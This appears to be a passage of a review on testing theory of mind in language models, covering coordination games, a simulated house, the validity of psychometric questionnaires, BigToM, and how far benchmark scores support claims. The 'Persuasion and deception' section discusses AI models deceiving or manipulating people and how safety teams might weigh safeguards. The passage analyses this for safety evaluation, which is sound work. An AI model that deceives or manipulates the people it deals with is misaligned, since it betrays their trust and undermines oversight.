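### Choosing the same word as a partner

In SimpleToM the model is still an observer answering questions. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) makes it a participant in a test that uses Schelling points (after the economist Thomas Schelling). A Schelling point is a choice that people converge on without communicating, because each expects the other to expect it. For example, two strangers who have to meet in a city without arranging a place might both go to the main station.

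In the test, two copies of a model each receive a profession and the same four words, and they win if they choose the same word. Suppose one is a tailor, the other is a surgeon, and the words are "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle". The best choice depends on what each player knows, and the prompt tells both players who knows what.

| What the players know | Expected word | Reason |
|---|---|---|
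| Each knows the other's profession | Stitches | It relates to both professions |
| The tailor knows the partner is a surgeon, but the surgeon does not know about the tailor | Scalpel | The surgeon can only go by their own profession, so the tailor should follow |
| Neither knows the other's profession | Bicycle | It does not depend on either profession |

Rocca and colleagues tested 14 models, from open models with 1 billion parameters to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model played ten scenarios under the three conditions with three different prompts, for a total of 90 games per model. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the expected word almost every time in the first two conditions. When neither player knew the other's profession, even Gemini struggled unless the prompt told it to think about what the other player knew.

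When one player knew more than the other, most of the other models reached the expected word in only about 20 to 30% of games. Two players choosing at random would reach it in 6%. The better-informed player usually made the mistake. For example, the tailor chose "fabric" or "stitches", as if the surgeon knew about the tailor. When neither player knew about the other, the other models mostly reached the expected word in 10 to 30% of games with the prompt about the other player's knowledge, and in almost none without it. In many failed games, the model correctly described what both players knew in its written reasoning but still chose the wrong word.

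The test is new enough that models are unlikely to have memorised it, and its middle condition clearly requires a player to set aside something they know. But each rate for one condition and one prompt comes from ten games, so 30% means three successes. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the scenarios and classified the reasoning, which may have helped it as a player if it makes the same word associations when playing as when writing.

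The expected answers are also open to dispute. A tailor who sees "scalpel" and "stitches" on the list could reasonably guess that the partner works in medicine and choose "stitches". Counting any match as a success would avoid this problem, but two copies of one model can match because they share quirks. Rocca and colleagues have not yet tested people, so nobody knows how often human pairs would choose "bicycle". They plan to test human pairs and to pair people with models.

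### Teamwork in a simulated house

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) puts several agents run by the same model into a simulated house. Each agent has private information, can enter only some rooms and can send a limited number of messages. To succeed, the agents have to work out what their partners don't know and tell them. Afterwards, the researchers ask each agent what another one knows, so they can compare how the agents act with what they report on the same task.

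On the hard set of tasks, none of the seven frontier models completed any task in all three attempts, yet they answered an average of 45.0% of the questions about beliefs correctly. This comparison uses a stricter measure for acting than for reporting. The table uses the average success rate per attempt for both.

| Model | Standard tasks: acting | Standard tasks: reporting | Hard tasks: acting | Hard tasks: reporting |
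|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |

A large gap between acting and answering questions remains on the hard tasks, but on the standard tasks both Gemini models did better at acting. How Juneja and colleagues built the hard set helps explain the difference. An AI agent wrote new tasks after seeing examples, and for the hard set 90% of the examples were tasks that current models had failed to complete. This selects for tasks that are hard to act on but not for questions that are hard to answer, which widens the gap. The hard tasks are useful for finding weaknesses, but they can't show how often models fail to use what they know in ordinary teamwork.

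### What else interaction demands

Interactive tests add their own auxiliary demands. A player has to understand the rules, remember earlier rounds, plan several steps ahead and work out how to act on a prediction. In the simulated house, an agent also has to find objects and ration its messages.

The score also depends on the partner. If two players each independently choose the right word half the time, the pair succeeds in only a quarter of games. Riemer and colleagues avoided this problem by pairing a model with a fixed program, but playing with a program simple enough to be predictable may not require any theory of mind.

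A good control keeps the game the same but removes the need to infer anything about the other player. Juneja and colleagues gave every agent all the private information and discarded the tasks that the agents still failed, so failures on the remaining tasks are unlikely to come from navigation alone. For the word game, a researcher could tell the model which word its partner will choose. If the model still chose a different word, it would be having trouble with the game itself, and its other failures would be weak evidence about its theory of mind.

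### A test of sexism and a reference letter

Researchers have compared the results of other psychological tests with how models behave in use. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models established questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, followed by related practical tasks. For sexism, the models wrote reference letters for men and women, and the researchers counted gender-stereotyped words. For racism, the models recommended neighbourhoods to Black and white users moving to American cities. For morality, the models gave advice on everyday dilemmas.

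Scores on the questionnaires correlated with one another much as they do in people. Models that scored higher for sexism also tended to score higher for racism, with a correlation of 0.47. But the scores correlated weakly or negatively with results on the practical tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, scored low for sexism but wrote letters for women that emphasised their warmth and generosity. Jung and colleagues found that the questionnaires had little ecological validity, the psychological term for agreement between test scores and real-world behaviour.

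With 17 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.49 to be significant at the 5% level, so all of these figures are uncertain, including the encouraging ones. The study is stronger evidence against assuming that a questionnaire predicts a model's conduct than it is evidence that the two are negatively correlated.

Jung and colleagues suggest that a blunt statement about women triggers a model's safety training, while a request for a letter does not. This explanation applies less well to theory of mind questions, which rarely touch on sensitive subjects. But the more general lesson, that tests can agree with one another without predicting behaviour, still applies.

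### Persuasion and deception

In children, theory of mind is only weakly linked to lying. A 2021 meta-analysis of 81 studies by Jennifer Lee and Kana Imuta found a correlation of about 0.23. Gernsbacher and Yergeau list several studies, most of them small, in which theory of mind scores did not predict deception, persuasion or related behaviour. Persuading or deceiving someone often involves working out what they believe, but these findings are a reason for caution in treating a model's score as a measure of how manipulative it could be.

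A model may also persuade someone without understanding them, by using arguments that work on most people or by trying one appeal after another until something works. DeepSeek's distilled model beat an opponent whose moves it often failed to predict when asked, and a model might likewise persuade people while failing questions about beliefs. Conversely, a model that answers every belief question correctly may not use those answers to mislead anyone, because its training discourages deception or because it can't turn the answers into a plan.

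If a safety team underestimates a model's capacity to deceive, it may release the model without safeguards. If it overestimates that capacity, it may spend money on unnecessary safeguards or hold back a useful product. If underestimating does, for example, 50 times as much harm as overestimating, safeguards are worthwhile whenever the chance that the model can deceive is above 1 in 51, or about 2%.

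Suppose also that the team starts with an estimate of 10%, and that the test is about as informative as such tests are about lying in children. A model that can deceive would get a low score 43% of the time, and one that can't would get a low score 57% of the time. A low score would reduce the estimate to just under 8%, still well above 2%. The team should keep the safeguards, and it would learn more from testing deception directly.

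Overestimating a tutoring program is usually more dangerous than underestimating it, because a school that takes a high score as proof that the program understands its pupils may stop checking whether it does. The school needs to know how the program performs under ordinary conditions, without a researcher's reminders about who knows what. A safety team needs to know how a model performs with those reminders, because someone who wants to misuse the model can write them into the prompt. On SimpleToM, GPT-4o scored 49.5% at predicting behaviour without help and 93.5% with a reminder and instructions to consider what each person knew.

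Riemer and colleagues likewise argue that the possibility of exploitation makes it more important to measure how models adapt to people. They expect people to welcome this adaptation from an AI system that works with them, but not from one whose interests conflict with their own.

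## Whether to keep, repair or replace the human tests

Researchers who accept many of these criticisms still disagree about what to do next. Some would keep the human tests and add controls. Others want to test directly for a causal model of how minds work, build tests for AI systems from scratch, or divide theory of mind into narrower abilities and perhaps drop the term.

### Keeping the tests and adding controls

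The least drastic repair is to keep the human tests but use several together, with new items, control questions and a human comparison group that answers the same items. Strachan and colleagues' 2024 study did this, and its results are the best argument for the approach. The controls suggested that LLaMA2-70B's near-perfect faux pas score came from a tendency to attribute ignorance. The human participants also made mistakes on stories about transparent containers. Without their answers, the models' mistakes on those stories would have looked like a weakness peculiar to models.

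Recruiting human participants is also the main expense. The original comparison used 250 participants, and the follow-up studies of faux pas and altered stories used another 1,657. A human baseline applies only to the items people answered, so a researcher who writes new items to avoid contamination has to recruit people again. Five tests can also share the same flaw. If they all consist of short stories that state who saw what, good scores on all five don't show how a model handles situations where this information isn't stated.

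Hu and colleagues doubt that more tests alone will end the disagreement about theory of mind in models. They observe that most of the positive evidence compares models' answers with people's, while most of the negative evidence comes from altered items meant to reveal whether models reach their answers as people do. Both sets of results can be correct. A larger set of tests won't satisfy someone who wants computation matching, which requires models to give the same answers as people through the same kind of process.

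### Testing for a causal model of minds

Muchovej and colleagues looked for a causal model in GPT-4o that links beliefs, desires and actions. They argue that users could be more confident that an AI system with such a model would give reasonable answers in situations far from its training data.

An early test of this kind is BigToM, from *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues, 2023). Its stories follow a template in which a character wants something, sees something and forms a belief, and then an event changes the facts. GPT-4 filled in the template 200 times. In one story, a barista named Noor fills a jug with oat milk, and a co-worker replaces the oat milk with almond milk. The team made 25 versions of each story by adding or leaving out sentences, such as one in which Noor sees the swap, which produced 5,000 items.

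For some questions, the reader has to work out what Noor believes or will do from what she saw. For others, the reader has to infer a character's belief from an action. In one, a pearl diver called Mei spots an oyster that looks the right size to contain a pearl. An octopus opens the oyster, which is empty, and swims away. Mei then dives to collect it, and the reader has to infer that she still expects a pearl.

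The table shows how the March 2023 version of GPT-4 did when the story did not state the character's original belief and the prompt contained no solved example. The last column counts a pair only if GPT-4 got both versions right.

| Question | True belief | False belief | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does she believe, given what she saw? | 99% | 98% | 97% |
| What will she do, given what she saw? | 98% | 81% | 79% |
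| What does she believe, given what she did? | 86% | 53% | 40% |

On the backward questions, GPT-4 got both versions right in 40% of pairs, which is almost the lowest share possible with scores of 86% and 53%. It got exactly one version right in about 59% of pairs. Since there were only two options, in those pairs it must have attributed the same belief to the character whichever way she acted. An average of the two scores, about 70%, would have hidden this.

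People also found the backward questions hard, scoring 82% on true beliefs and 72% on false ones. Gandhi and colleagues attribute this to uncertainty about whether the character had found out about the event, so ambiguous items may also explain some of GPT-4's errors. GPT-4 wrote the stories itself, but it scored similarly on a set written by Anthropic's Claude 2.

*AGENT* (Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2021) tested earlier kinds of AI system with 3D animations modelled on infant experiments. In one kind of trial, a simple shape crosses a medium-sized obstacle to reach one object but gives up on another object behind an obstacle of similar difficulty. When both objects then appear together, the AI system should rate the shape's next move as more surprising if the shape goes for the object it gave up on. The tests leave out false belief because they cover concepts that children grasp earlier.

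Shu and colleagues compared a system that inferred agents' preferences from their movements, using built-in assumptions about physics and about how agents weigh rewards against effort, with a neural network that learned from examples. After training on all four kinds of scenario, the first system scored 96% and the network 90%, compared with 91% for individual people and 50% for guessing. When one kind of scenario was left out of the training, the first system scored 94% and the network 71%.

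The network had partly relied on shortcuts. In some trials the shape always moved away from the object behind the harder obstacle, so the network could predict its path without considering which object it preferred. Researchers exposed this by leaving a whole kind of scenario out of training, and they could do the same with language models if they knew what was in the training data. However, the comparison favoured the system with built-in assumptions, because those assumptions were close to the principles the animations illustrate.

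Tests of this kind need small, simplified worlds in which researchers can work out every right answer, so they leave out much of what makes people hard to read. They are also based on the assumption that people use a theory to understand one another. Some psychologists think people do this partly by imagining themselves in the other person's place. If so, people might also fall short of the near-perfect consistency that Muchovej and colleagues required of GPT-4o.

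### Building tests for AI systems from the start

Sühr and colleagues would replace the human tests. They argue that AI researchers have to repeat all the usual steps for making a psychological test. Researchers choose the behaviour of interest, propose the traits behind it and write items. They then give the items to a sample of the population, fit a statistical model and revise the items until the model fits well, including on answers not used to fit it. They should use the scores to predict behaviour only after completing these steps.

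Sühr and colleagues' best argument is that the traits worth measuring may be different for models. They suggest that anxiety may mean nothing for a language model, and that models may vary in ways that people do not. One possible trait, which is not their example, is leakage, meaning how often a model assumes someone knows facts that appear in its prompt but that the person has no way of knowing. A developer could write items to measure leakage and then check whether the scores predict which models reveal one user's private details to another. Sühr and colleagues want researchers to test predictions like this, which could easily fail and so would be good evidence for the test if they succeeded.

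AI researchers also have tools that psychologists lack. They can reorder the answer options and retest the same model, which has no memory of the first attempt. They can also train every model on the same practice material before a test to reduce the advantage of models that have already seen similar questions.

The main drawback is that Sühr and colleagues offer a procedure, not a finished test. They also leave open how a test could stay valid as new models arrive. The word game that Rocca and colleagues gave to pairs of models in 2026 is a partial example. They designed it for models, but 14 models and ten scenarios are too few for the statistical work Sühr and colleagues describe.

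Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, recommends starting from human theories instead. A nomological network is the set of relationships that Cronbach and Meehl wanted researchers to state and check for each construct. Freiesleben would take these networks from psychology because people will understand "reasoning" or "theory of mind" in the human sense, whatever a test-maker intends. Researchers can revise a network if abilities turn out to be related differently in models. Networks are also easier to check in models than in people, because the same model can take any number of tests.

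Sühr and colleagues partly agree. They accept that a test for a trait with a clear human counterpart has to fit what psychologists know about that trait. But Freiesleben's main example is reasoning, and psychologists have a well-supported account of the abilities it involves. For theory of mind, they have no agreed list of component abilities, and their tests barely correlate with one another, so AI researchers can borrow much less from psychology.

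### Dividing theory of mind or dropping the term

In 2015 Sara Schaafsma and colleagues proposed identifying the basic processes involved in theory of mind, which might include following someone's gaze or keeping two versions of a fact in mind, and then rebuilding a more precise concept from them. The philosopher Joe Gough argued in 2022 that researchers use "theory of mind" for several different things and should drop the term in some contexts.

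Two years later, François Quesque and experts from several disciplines tried to agree on a shared vocabulary in *Defining key concepts for mental state attribution*. They had good reason to, since the experts they polled disagreed even about whether "mentalizing" and "theory of mind" are strict synonyms.

The best argument for dividing theory of mind is that separate scores are more informative than a total. Overall scores on CogToM were high, for example, but most models did badly on questions about what someone else can see.

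Studies of models' internal workings may help to identify the steps in a theory of mind task. Sahin and colleagues wrote pairs of prompts that differed in whether a belief still matched the facts, in which answer was correct, or in both. Largely different attention heads responded to the two kinds of change. When both changed at once, the pattern of effects across heads closely followed the sum of the patterns for each change alone, with a correlation of 0.98 in Qwen. In this simple task, noticing that a belief is out of date and retrieving the answer seem to be separate steps, so a test could measure each one.

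Dividing theory of mind into narrower abilities also creates problems. Each ability needs its own test items and evidence of validity, and a model that has all of them may still fail to combine them in a conversation. Even if researchers drop the term "theory of mind", people who confide in a chatbot will still want to know whether it understands them.

A team that has to test a model now can report each ability separately, with matched controls and a human baseline for each. Tests built for AI systems may eventually predict behaviour better than the human tests do, but nobody has yet shown this for theory of mind.

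### A review of 445 benchmarks

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing AI models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how well benchmark makers support their claims. The review started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search, screening by an AI model and a manual check left 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models, which 29 experts then reviewed.

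About 78% of the articles defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers considered nearly half of those definitions contested. Only 53% gave evidence of construct validity, 32% compared models with people, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, while 41% relied at least partly on invented tasks, such as FANToM's questions about fictional conversations.

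These percentages are approximate. When second reviewers read 46 of the articles, their agreement with the first reviewers averaged 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The review also missed benchmarks that companies release without a conference paper. Still, the finding that nearly every article had a weakness somewhere doesn't depend on the exact figures.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. The table shows how each could apply to a theory of mind test.

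| Recommendation | Possible use in a theory of mind test |
|---|---|
| Define what the benchmark measures | State which abilities it covers and leaves out, and score each one separately |
| Measure only that | Test story comprehension and physical knowledge on their own |
| Choose representative items | Sample many kinds of social situation, and word the same question in several ways |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused material | Name the human test behind each item, and compare scores on old and new items |
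| Prepare for contamination | Keep some items secret, and search training text for the others where possible |
| Use statistics to compare models | Report the number of items and the margin of error |
| Analyse the errors | Check whether wrong answers favour the old location or the facts in the prompt |
| Justify construct validity | Explain why the score should be informative about the ability and its intended use |

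### Fitting the claim to the evidence

Bean and colleagues mainly advise people who build benchmarks. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) also helps people who already have a score work out what claims it supports. It quotes Cronbach and Meehl's remark that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences". On this view, an imperfect benchmark can still support a modest claim.

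They first separate claims about a construct, such as reasoning, from claims about a criterion, which researchers can measure directly, such as accuracy on a set of exam questions. They then consider construct validity and four other forms of validity. Content validity is whether the items cover the relevant cases, and external validity is whether the result holds in other settings. Criterion validity is whether the score agrees with an accepted standard or a later outcome, and consequential validity concerns the effects of using the score. A claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what was measured.

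Their main example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. If the questions cover those subjects well, a high score supports the claim that a model can answer questions of this kind. To claim that it can answer specialised science questions in general, a researcher also needs results from other formats and fields. A claim about general reasoning also requires evidence that the score reflects reasoning more than memorised knowledge.

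Salaudeen and colleagues argue that no single checklist can determine whether a claim is valid, because systems and their uses keep changing. Bean and colleagues' checklists are still useful for catching omissions, such as a missing margin of error. Deciding whether the evidence is strong enough takes judgment, and Salaudeen and colleagues describe their own ratings of the GPQA claims as subjective.

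### Four claims from one set of scores

The same approach works for theory of mind. A researcher could write 200 pairs of new stories about moved objects. Each pair would have a false-belief version, a true-belief control in which the character watches the move, leaves and comes back, and a factual question about where the object is now. The model would then play 200 rounds of a cooperative game in which it has to work out what its partner does not know. It might get 94% of the false-belief items, 71% of the true-belief controls and 88% of the factual questions right, and succeed in 62% of the rounds.

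With 200 items of each kind, the margin of error is about 3 points for the 94% and 6 points for the 71%, so the gap between them is too large to be chance. The model must have got both versions right in at least 65% of the pairs (94 + 71 − 100) and at most 71%. It leans toward naming the old location, but it can't have done so every time, because then it would have got no complete pairs. One simple explanation for both scores is that the model follows what the character saw in 65% of the pairs and, in the rest, names the old location about 83% of the time.

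Trouble following the story explains only some of the failures. The model missed 12% of the factual questions and 29% of the controls. Even if every factual mistake fell on a pair with a failed control, the model would still have given the object's location correctly but been wrong about a character who had watched the move in 17% of pairs.

The factual questions also cast doubt on some of the passes. Since the model did better on the false-belief items than on the factual questions, in at least 6% of the pairs it correctly predicted where the character would search but failed to say where the object was. If only pairs with all three answers right count as passes, the score is between 53% and 71%.

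The 62% success rate is hard to interpret without control rounds in which both players have all the information. If the model succeeds in 64% of those rounds, most of its failures have little to do with what its partner knows. If it succeeds in 98%, its main difficulty is probably working out what its partner does not know, or acting on it.

| Claim about the model | Do the scores support it? | Evidence the claim needs |
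|---|---|---|
| It answers these false-belief items correctly | Yes, 94% of the time | A sound answer key |
| It keeps track of what characters in short stories know | Partly, in 65 to 71% of pairs | Paired controls, reworded questions, and new stories with different plots |
| It takes account of what others know when it deals with them | Not yet | The same game with all information shared, human scores, and other tasks and partners, including people |
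| It understands other minds | No | Consistent reasoning about beliefs, desires and emotions across many settings, and success with many kinds of people, including autistic people |

The last claim is the least clear because it depends on what "understands" means. If it means answering and acting as an understanding person would, a wide enough range of behaviour could eventually support the claim. If it means using the same kind of process as people, researchers also need evidence about how the model works. Freiesleben points out that studies of models' internal workings have mostly explained narrow behaviours so far. Even with a clear result, researchers could disagree about whether a process that handles beliefs, photographs and computer code alike is understanding built from general parts or a substitute for it.

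Many users can avoid this dispute by directly measuring what they care about. A school choosing a tutoring program can check whether the program identifies what pupils have misunderstood, and whether pupils learn more when it does. In Salaudeen and colleagues' terms, the school would be making a claim about a criterion. It would still need to test the program with enough pupils and in enough subjects, but it would not have to show that the program understands other minds.
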